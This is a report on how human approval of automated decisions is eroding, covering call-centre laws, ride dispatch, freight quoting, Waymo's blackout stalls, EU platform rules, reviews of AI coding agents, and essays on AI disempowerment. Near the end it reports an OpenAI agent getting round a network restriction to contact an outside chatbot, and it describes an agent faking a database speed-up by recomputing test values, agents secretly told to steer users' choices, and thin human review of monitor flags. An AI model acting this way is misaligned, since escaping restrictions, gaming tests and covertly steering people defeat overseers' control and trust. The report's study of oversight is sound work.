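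The three-minute limit is an average and does not apply to every call, as Infobae's *Ya es oficial* (2026) points out. Out of 100 callers, a company could answer 80 in one minute and 15 in 13 minutes, an average of 2.9 minutes for those 95, and leave the other five waiting even longer. Telecinco's *Atender llamadas en menos de tres minutos y prohibir contestadores automáticos* (2026) reports that the industry association DigitalES still considers the limit too strict, objecting that it amounts to the standard for emergency lines and would force thousands of companies to overstaff their call centres. Short waits do require some staff to be idle part of the time.

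The same Spanish law sets much longer deadlines for resolving the customer's problem. Companies have two hours to respond about an interrupted service, five days for a wrong charge and 15 working days for most other complaints. Because the deadline for the decision is separate from the one for the conversation, a person has plenty of time to approve a refund.

California's AB 1609 applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It limits later holds to 15 minutes each and an hour in total, according to Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026). A company only has to make a good-faith effort to meet these limits, and National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* explains that commercially reasonable standards designed for compliance are enough. PYMNTS's *California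 Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports that the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a fixed clock would push staff to end calls early to reach the next person in the queue. This is plausible, since reviewers with a long queue also have reason to check less carefully.

Polish Express' *Masz prawo do rozmowy z człowiekiem* reports that the right to talk to a human in Ireland comes from a European Union directive on financial services sold at a distance. The right applies while a customer is deciding whether to buy, when a wrong answer about a loan or an insurance policy does the most damage.

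New York City's proposal would also stop businesses from blaming the technology for unlawful conduct, as Air Canada tried to do. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* quotes the law professor Adam Levitin, who cautions that a human representative who has to follow a script or lacks authority may not be able to solve the problem either. His concern applies to all of these rules. Moffatt exchanged e-mails with Air Canada for months, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline paid the refund only after the tribunal ordered it to.

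## Dispatch, freight and driverless vehicles

A company that moves people or goods makes decisions on three time scales. It plans over days, for example when it chooses how many vans to run on Friday. It dispatches over seconds or minutes, when it picks a driver for a passenger or a price for a load. The vehicle then has to brake and steer within fractions of a second.

| Decision | Time available | What a person can still approve |
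|---|---|---|
| Planning (routes, fleet size, staffing) | Days | The whole plan |
| Dispatch (which driver, what price) | Seconds to minutes | Unusual cases, and the rules for the rest |
| Vehicle control (braking, steering) | Fractions of a second | Nothing while the vehicle is moving |

At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres a second. If a remote employee took ten seconds to approve braking, the car would be 140 metres further on. A remote employee can still help a driverless car if it stops first. Stopping gives the employee minutes to decide, provided the car is not in anyone's way.

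### Why ride platforms wait before assigning a driver

Early ride platforms sent the closest driver as soon as a passenger asked for a car. *Dynamic Batching of Online Arrivals to Leverage Economies of Scale* (2023) explains that this made matching less efficient overall, so platforms began to collect requests for a few seconds and assign them together.

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023), a paper on the American platform Lyft, gives an example of how waiting to assign drivers can reduce the time they spend driving to passengers. At 6:00 a passenger asks for a car. Driver B is two minutes away and driver A is three, so a platform that decides at once sends B. At 6:01 a second passenger, five minutes from B and ten from A, asks for a car. Only A is free, so the two drives take 2 + 10 = 12 minutes in total. If the platform had waited and sent A to the first passenger and B to the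 second, the drives would have taken 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

The platform would have had to wait a minute to find this better match, but real platforms wait less. Lyft matches every few seconds. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Vehicle Dispatching in Dynamic Car-Hailing* (2021) gives an interval of several seconds for the Chinese platform DiDi, short enough that customers do not notice.

A wait this short helps only where requests are frequent. If passengers in a neighbourhood request cars at random, once every five seconds on average, the chance of a second request within ten seconds of the first is 86%. If they request one every five minutes on average, the chance is 3%, and the platform usually delays the first passenger without any benefit. A fixed interval can therefore be a poor choice. *Timing the Match* (2025) instead trains software to choose when to match, aiming to minimise total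 waiting time.

*A prediction-based forward-looking vehicle dispatching strategy for dynamic ride-pooling* (2024) models shared rides in which passengers cancel if they have no car within a maximum time. Until then, the software can leave a passenger unmatched in case a better pairing becomes available.

Like batch auctions on a stock exchange, these intervals improve the outcome by making everyone wait a little, but they are too short for human approval. There are more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten passengers with ten drivers, and nobody could check the software's choice in a few seconds. A check would also do little for the passengers, since a poor match usually delays them by a few minutes.

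Staff at Lyft have controlled matching mainly through the weights and filters that the software applies to possible matches. The method in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* now also adjusts the weights in real time. Staff can still set the software's goals, but they no longer approve each change to the weights.

### Freight quotes in 32 seconds

Some dispatch decisions leave a little more time. C.H. Robinson is an American broker that finds trucking companies for businesses with goods to ship. It manages about 37 million shipments a year, worth $23 billion in freight, and uses AI agents to quote prices, take orders and track loads. All the figures in the table come from the company.

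| Task | Before | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Replying to a request for a price | 17–20 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Share of price requests answered | About 65% | 100% |
| Processing an e-mailed order | Up to four hours | 90 seconds |
| Checking on missed pickups | By hand | 95% automated |

The chief financial officer gave the reply times in FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*, and MarketBeat's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Touts “Lean AI” Gains as Freight Demand Stays Muted* reports the share of requests answered. The Star Tribune's *Eden Prairie’s C.H. Robinson, a logistics stalwart, disrupting industry with AI* gives the time for an e-mailed order. C.H. Robinson (2026) said in January that automating the pickup checks for loads too small to fill a truck saved more than 350 hours of manual work a day.

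C.H. Robinson (2026) reported hundreds of connected agents by March, compared with just over 30 when its chief executive gave an earlier interview, McKinsey's *Discipline meets disruption*. In that interview he claimed a productivity gain of more than 40% since the end of 2022, but also said the company had only been entering the early stages of AI a year earlier. If so, the agents cannot account for all of the gain.

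People still handle some exceptions. In slides from May, C.H. Robinson (2026) shows an agent asking a trucking company about a shipment with no pickup confirmation, learning that the goods were not ready, and working out the next steps. Cases that need judgement go to a person.

The higher response rate may matter more to the company than the faster replies. The company now answers about 54% more requests than before, including many that its staff used to leave unanswered. If a person spent two minutes approving each price, customers would still get an answer in about two and a half minutes, roughly seven times as fast as before. Approval would be expensive mainly because each reviewer could handle only about 30 prices an hour.

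A wrong price on a single load does little damage, because the average shipment is worth about $620. But if the agents priced every shipment and a fault made all the prices 10% too low, the company would undercharge by about $260,000 an hour. A pre-authorised limit on each price would stop a quote of $6 for a $600 load, but it would probably let a 10% error through. Somebody watching the average profit on the day's loads could catch that error without approving any individual price.

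These figures give little evidence on whether slower brokers lose business, which is the third premise of the argument from speed. The Star Tribune reported that C.H. Robinson's shares had returned 60% since the start of 2025, compared with 37% and 8% for two competitors, but investors may simply have been rewarding lower costs. A broker that starts answering the third of its requests it previously left unanswered presumably wins some loads from others, but the published figures do not show how many.

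### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with no driver inside. The cars drive themselves but can signal remote employees for guidance. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. The times below come mainly from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), a republished San Francisco Chronicle report based on the mayor's text messages, but the first comes from a local news report reposted by Lightsource.

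- About 2:30 p.m.: The blackout starts, and within moments someone reports a stalled Waymo at a dark traffic light.
- 4 p.m.: Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still carrying passengers and is monitoring the situation.
- 5:46 p.m.: Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire.
- 6 p.m.: Waymo pauses its service.
- 8:24 p.m.: The chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear.

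Waymo published its own explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage. However, the outage also caused a sudden rise in these requests, which created a backlog and left some cars waiting in already congested streets.

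A Waymo director told city supervisors in March that the cars had handled the early stages without many problems. He said the number of remote checks grew towards evening and overloaded the system, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure must count stops, because Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* puts the whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800 cars.

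Some of these stops delayed emergency crews. According to the SFCTA, the city's transport planning authority, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars in person. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

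### A review queue that overflowed

KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Even if all 70 worked at once, each would cover about 43 cars. According to the SFCTA's account of the same hearing, Waymo declined to disclose this ratio, so the number on duty on the night of the blackout is unknown.

One person can cover dozens of cars if the cars run into trouble at different times, but a blackout gives hundreds of them the same problem at once. Suppose the available staff could answer 120 requests an hour, twice the usual demand of 60, and a blackout raised demand to 600. The line would grow by 480 cars an hour, so after 15 minutes 120 cars would be waiting and the next car to send a request would wait an hour. The line would eventually stop growing because waiting cars don't send new requests, but by then much of the fleet would be stopped in the street.

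Stopping also no longer worked as a temporary measure. One car pausing at a quiet junction does little harm, but when many stop at busy junctions, they block traffic, including one another. According to an analysis at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, clearing the gridlock may require moving certain cars first. Answering requests in order of arrival could clear a car to move while the car blocking it still waits. Waymo later told supervisors that it had created a triage system for such problems.

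Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when it had few cars, and that it was revising them to match its current size. It began sending the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many people it had added.

In the example, Waymo would have needed five times as many staff within minutes, or one-fifth as many requests. Most of the extra staff would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Fewer requests would also help in an earthquake, which might cut the cars off from remote staff. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, argues in the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.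 In the same report, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, calls for rules that guarantee backup remote staff.

The safety of dropping the confirmations depends on how often they prevent a mistake. Waymo has not said how many of the 7,000 crossings a person confirmed, or how often a person told a car to wait. If people refused one request in 200, dropping 1,000 requests would allow five crossings that a person would have stopped. A serious collision at any of those could do more harm than a great deal of waiting. But waiting cars can hold up an ambulance, and most of the harm from that delay falls on people other than Waymo.

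For routine crossings, requiring fewer confirmations was probably a better remedy than adding staff, since the cars had handled many dark junctions well and extra staff could hardly have arrived in time. The hotline did need more staff, because a dispatcher reporting a blocked fire engine needs to reach a person who is not also handling requests from cars. Since 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required that emergency crews be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

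Waymo could also have taken its cars off the road sooner. About three and a half hours passed between the first complaint and the pause. Waymo had too few people to judge each crossing, but a manager had time to decide for the whole fleet, and that single decision would have removed most of the requests. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

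Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm in November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), it paused the service at around 11 a.m., but by then one car had blocked a flooded junction and another had broken down. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars had also contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked California for new standards. An update for power cuts does not prepare cars for crowds or floods, so remote staff can expect more sudden surges in requests.

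### Automated dispatch, human suspension

Ride and delivery platforms also use software to decide which drivers and couriers may keep working. Blocking a worker's account can take away their income, and it is rarely as urgent as finding a passenger a car. The European Union's Platform Work Directive has different rules for these two kinds of decision.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) lets platforms keep using software to assign jobs. Platforms must explain the software's main criteria to workers and assess its effects with workers' representatives at least every two years. They must also have enough trained staff with the authority to override it. This puts people on the loop at best, because a courier has usually delivered the meal before anyone could reconsider the assignment.

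Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, whether the worker is an employee or self-employed. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Most workers can then ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

The article makes no exception for short suspensions. If a passenger reports at 2 a.m. that a driver is drunk, software can page an employee, but only the employee may suspend the account. A false report can cost a driver a night's pay, whereas isolating a laptop by mistake usually does little harm. This is a good reason to require a person to decide, but it means the platform has to keep someone on duty all night.

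Automated dispatch can be hard to distinguish from an automated restriction. The directive's preamble defines a restriction as any limit on someone's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to jobs. Sending a courier no orders for a week because of poor ratings would seem to fit this definition. Ranking the courier a little lower each time might cut earnings almost as much, without any decision that looks like a suspension.

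The article also does not specify how carefully the person must decide. Someone could approve hundreds of suspensions recommended by software, much as Citigroup's trader clicked through 711 warnings. The written reasons and the right to a review make this riskier for the platform, which may have to defend each decision and pay compensation if it infringed a worker's rights.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) found in late November that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, while eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, adds Lithuania, making four of the 27 by the deadline, and reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic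 had met parts of the directive.

Spain and Belgium already had laws that presume platform workers are employees, according to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*, but employment status is separate from the question of who decides to suspend a worker. Poland published a draft law in August and received more than 700 comments. Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* reports that the ministry could not say when the draft would reach the cabinet.

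The European Commission can take countries that miss a directive's deadline to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delays with a different directive. But Human Rights Watch notes that employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of this directive, and suggests that some governments may be waiting to see whether it is weakened.

Until their countries act, many of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers have to rely on EU data protection law, which lets people ask for human intervention after software alone has made a decision with serious effects. If software suspends a courier by mistake, the courier can get a person to look at the case, but only after the account has stopped working.

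## Approval of AI agents' work when no outside deadline exists

A change to a company's software can usually wait an hour or a day for somebody to read it, because the delay doesn't let a rival take the profit or an intruder spread through a network. But people are also requiring approval for less of what AI agents do in programming and research, largely because one person now supervises several agents and each agent stops working when it asks for approval.

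Suppose a programmer runs five agents, and each works for four minutes before it asks permission for something. If she answers immediately, she gets about 75 requests an hour. At ten seconds each, they take up less than a quarter of her time. If she spends a full minute on each, she can keep only four agents busy, by the fan-out rule, and has no time for anything else. Reading carefully does no serious harm here, but she gets less done.

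### How approval changes with experience

Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, by default asks the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, reports that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%.

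Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A person who approves every step can object by refusing one, but once the steps run automatically, the only way to object is to interrupt. These users have therefore moved from approving each step (in the loop) to supervising the agent as it works (on the loop). The interruption rates don't measure whether they step in at the right moments, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake.

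Anthropic describes the change as a gradual build-up of trust, but acknowledges that some users may be adjusting a default setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on automation from the start. The agents have also changed. In Anthropic's study of its own engineers, Claude Code went from completing about 10 actions before it needed human input to about 20 in six months.

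Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to *the human in the loop illusion*, published in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. This could mean that the agent mostly proposes sensible actions or that users hardly look at them. Anthropic puts average use of the tool at 20 hours a week. If the agent asked once a minute, a user who refused 7% of requests would still refuse about 84 actions a week. Automatic approval would let all of them through unless the user interrupted in time.

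### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

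| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. It changed little when the target was announced but rose as each developer used AI more, so the volume of work probably put more pressure on review than the target date did. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

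Reviewers did about as much careful review as before, with the median reviewer commenting on about three pull requests a month throughout. But by these figures, of every 100 additional pull requests, roughly 12 got a written comment from a person, 46 got a person's approval without comment, and 42 got no human review.

Fatigue explains only part of this. Late in the study, the company deliberately removed human approval for some pull requests by sending them through AI review and automatic approval. An approval without a comment can also come from someone who read a simple change and had nothing to add. Reviewers also did not approve AI-written code without scrutiny. AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others of similar size by the same author in the same month, but they drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

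### What flat revert rates show

Developers undo a faulty change with another change, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the study, and the share that developers merged stayed roughly level, going from 91% to 85%. If human reviewers had been catching many serious errors and nothing had replaced their checks, the company should have had to revert more of its changes. The lack of a rise in reverts is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

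The merge and revert rates are weak evidence that review remained as good as before. A reviewer who approves everything also produces a high merge rate. The revert rate is a share of all pull requests, so it can fall even when there are more reverts, and customers who run into faults care about the number. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

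Developers also repair many faults by adding a fix and leaving the original change in place. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than output as a whole. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature, but they call this link coarse. Developers also do not revert faults they have not noticed, such as a security hole that no attacker has used yet.

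Even if quality really did hold up, the study cannot show whether the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch or people had never caught much. If people had never caught much, then c in the break-even rule was low all along and the approvals were not worth requiring.

AI reviewers can miss requirements that nobody wrote down, and this weakness might not show up in the revert rate for a long time. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe an agent told to speed up a simple database, which stores a value under a name and returns it later. The agent made it six times as fast and passed every test, but its program did not store the values. The test values were predictable, so the program recomputed them each time. Nobody had written down that the database must keep what users put in it, because that seemed too obvious. A second AI that checks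 the code against the same written requirements could easily accept it. A person who knows what a database is for would probably object, but only if they read the code.

### Who skips review

People who run many agents have their code reviewed least often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024, before agents were in use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it.

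Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout the period. Their rate was about 50% in early 2024, already lower than other people's, so agents seem to have widened an existing difference.

Studies of open-source software appear to disagree about how often code is reviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests (proposed code changes) by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. These findings can both be true because one is about pull requests and the other is about projects. If nine small projects review everything and one huge project reviews very little, the typical project reviews everything even though most pull requests get no review.

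Projects that skip review seem to choose which changes to merge without it. According to *3100 Opinions*, they merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For changes by people, the share merged without review was between 8% and 14% for every type. If these projects are sorting changes by risk, they are roughly following the break-even rule.

Agents' pull requests also merge faster than people's in these projects, the opposite of what He and colleagues found. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that agents may get smaller and better-defined tasks, which would explain the speed. The requests of four of the five agents studied drew more comments than people's did, so the faster merging does not mean that nobody reads them.

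### Whether supervising agents wears down the supervisor

The problem so far has been a shortage of time, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also makes people worse at supervising them. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which pointed out that automation takes away the practice operators need. Because the machine handles the ordinary cases, the operator loses skill and loses track of what is going on, but must still take over in the rare cases the machine cannot handle, which are usually the hardest.

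Mitchell and colleagues describe two ways that human review can decline. Approval fatigue can set in during a single session, while skill loss takes longer. A programmer who no longer writes code gradually gets worse at spotting bad code, and a beginner who starts with agents may never learn to spot it. A break helps with fatigue but doesn't restore lost skill, so they recommend that people also regularly do some of the work without AI.

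User approval may also create a feedback loop, because developers often judge and train AI systems by whether users approve of the results. A tired user tends to approve text that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If training rewards those approvals, the next version will produce text that sounds more confident and is easier to skim, making careful review even less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it. No one has yet measured how strong the effect is for agents.

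The evidence for the argument is uneven. In one cited study, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This bears directly on supervision, and the database that stored nothing shows why the assumption about tests is dangerous. Another study measured weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study did not examine supervision, and using the brain less during a task is different from losing an ability. Other evidence consists of programmers' own reports of boredom and inattention. A stronger test would follow the same supervisors for months and count how many errors they catch.

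Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. Anthropic's figures give the objection some support, since experienced users who stopped approving each step still intervened.

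Tools that explain what an agent is doing might also solve the problem, and Mitchell and colleagues agree that such tools are needed. But explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system more than they should, and no screen design can make up for hours of continuous approvals.

The last objection to supervision is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will not need it. One reply is that nobody has built such agents, and another is that current rules require oversight. The strongest reply is that training agents on human approval, one of the main methods for making supervision unnecessary, works only if people approve carefully.

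### How AI research passes to agents

AI companies use agents to develop their next models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides what people hand over to agents into work, review and decisions. Agents first write the code and prepare the training data. Other agents then check the results and watch for harmful behaviour. Finally, agents choose which experiments to run and authorise major steps, such as starting an expensive training run or releasing a model.

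| Stage | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Work | Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, as of November |
| Review | Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and people review about 50 |
| Decisions | People still set the overall direction and authorise major steps |

As agents speed up the other steps, each step that people keep takes up a larger share of the total time, as Amdahl's law predicts. Managers who need three days to decide on a release are therefore more likely to come under pressure to hurry or delegate the decision.

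Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, sessions would finish about five times as fast, but the company would not necessarily get five times as much done. An engineer with several sessions open can attend to only one at a time. Some of the others may have no urgent work, and an idle session costs far less than an idle engineer.

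The 50 reviewed transcripts amount to one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts and, by Pistillo and colleagues' estimate, one in every one to two million overall. This figure counts only dedicated safety review and leaves out engineers who check their own agents' work. Fifty could be enough if the software reliably picked out the worst cases. Anthropic says it has not extensively tested the summaries that reviewers rely on or the human review itself.

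A sudden rise in serious flags would be harder to handle. At 50 a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to review. A company would presumably add reviewers, but Waymo's blackout shows how quickly a queue can outgrow the available staff.

Even when a person starts reviewing an AI agent's actions quickly, the agent may keep running for hours. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pausing the run at the first flag would have given the reviewer the same time to investigate without letting the agent continue.

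Some figures make the handover of decisions to AI agents look more advanced than it is. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve it. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the figure that safety assessments and release decisions are increasingly passing to agents, but their own report finds that people still make the major decisions.

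People can also remain decision-makers in name only. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent trial in which participants' AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agents influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they will never delegate. Anthropic is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones.

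### Telling real approval from formal approval

If a bank's staff approve an AI agent's work by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as one that handles the whole task and asks for help only when unsure, even if the software still requires a click each time. They suggest four main measures for detecting reflexive approval.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Complicated actions get approval as quickly as simple ones | The reviewer may have left the window open and gone for coffee |
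| Edit rate | Reviewers never change a proposal | The proposals may need no changes |
| Rejection rate | Refusals fall as the day goes on | The later proposals may be better |
| Planted errors | Reviewers approve actions known to be wrong | Reviewers may guess that it is a test |

The first measure would have identified the Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings in under 40 seconds. The first three measures are easy to collect because the software already records them, but they cannot show whether a reviewer decided correctly. If 3% of proposals are wrong, a reviewer who rejects exactly those has the same rejection rate as one who rejects 3% at random.

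The company can tell these two reviewers apart by planting errors. It inserts an incorrect action into the queue, and the software blocks the action if the reviewer approves it. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of c in the break-even rule. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. If the reviewer catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50–70%. A team that handles 1,000 approvals a week and plants errors in 1% of them would need ten weeks to plant 100. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since a reviewer who spots an obvious typing mistake may still miss a plausible bad decision.

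Other industries already use planted test cases to check people's work. American airport screeners see images of fake weapons on their X-ray displays, and medical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the testers already know. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies do the same by planting flaws in agents' work and in the proposals that managers approve. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Such tests probably overstate how much people catch, because reviewers pay more attention when they suspect a test.

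Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measures are also a form of workplace surveillance, and that people will adapt to whatever their managers count. If managers reward long review times, reviewers will leave windows open for longer. Mitchell and colleagues would respond to a missed error by giving the reviewer a break, a change of task or retraining. They also recommend removing output targets that discourage careful review. A company that counts merged pull requests, for example, gives everyone a reason to approve them.

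Retraining won't help a reviewer who has too much to review. The programmer with 75 requests an hour has less than a minute for each, however skilled or rested she is. If pre-authorised limits covered 65 routine ones, such as running tests or editing files that she can easily restore, she could spend several minutes on each of the other ten.

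## Does competition have to remove human approval?

Programmers are approving less of what agents do even though no outside deadline forces them to hurry. Several writers on AI risk go much further and predict that competition will push people out of important decisions across the economy, in government and in war. If they are right, an organisation that insists on human approval will eventually give it up or lose to one that does not.

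### Five arguments that competition favours autonomy

Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which compares routes and shows the best one but lets the driver decide whether to take it. The essayist Gwern responds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such "tool AIs" will lose to "agent AIs", which act by themselves.

One of Gwern's reasons is Amdahl's law. If a person takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. Gwern also cites Knight Capital, arguing that a high-speed trading firm cannot keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, so it struggles to intervene when something breaks. Knight is a poor example because it received warning e-mails for an hour and a half before the market opened, and it had a limit that it had never connected to its order system.

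Gwern's better example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team, and it has little to do with speed. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the human players' mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. An approver who blocks more good moves than bad ones does harm even if approval is instant. But chess has one fixed goal, which can be fully specified in the program. A manager who approves a payment may know something about the supplier that the software has no record of.

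Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would improve faster if it could ask for more photographs of cats. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned from records of human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself. This is a good argument for autonomy during training, but a program can request photographs or play Go without having permission to move money. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

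Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells a series of invented stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the first, companies use software to automate management, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other because they negotiate faster. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people, and the companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive. The ending is the same in another version, where engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third, where the banks automate too.

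Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, restraining a single company or AI system would achieve little while the pressure on all of them remained, so he would reduce that pressure. The stories do not rely on trading as evidence. They also leave open the possibility that a fully automated company could still pay its profits to shareholders, who could spend them on what people need. For the stories to end badly, the software must also stop acting in the owners' interest, or the owners must be unable to agree on a limit they would all prefer.

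In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) explains why the software might stop acting in its owners' interest. Natural selection needs variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how widely each variant spreads. AI systems have all three, since companies use many different systems, build new ones from old ones, and copy those that do well. Selection could therefore favour a system that is hard to switch off, or one that merely looks useful to its owner. In his scenario, people check the software's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, they drop the checks to save time.

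Hendrycks mentions securities trading as a job that companies already give to AI, but his main historical evidence is the development of AI itself. The chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, whereas its successors taught themselves and were much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the companies using these systems must stop approving the systems' actions.

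*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that society might fail to stop the process because AI could reduce people's influence over companies and governments. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people influence even when nobody is voting or protesting. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, governments have less reason to listen to citizens, and automated companies can use their wealth to lobby against rules that would keep people involved. The paper mentions trading only in passing, describing financial markets that become too fast for people as part of a possible future, although small share trades reached that point in 2007.

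Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, relies most on the example of trading. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes stock trading as a field where people cannot intervene in milliseconds, and asks whether militaries could have a "flash war" that escalates as quickly as a flash crash. He also asks how a military should respond if its rival's weapons make bad decisions but make them faster. This question goes further than the other arguments because it suggests that autonomy could spread in war even if it made decisions worse.

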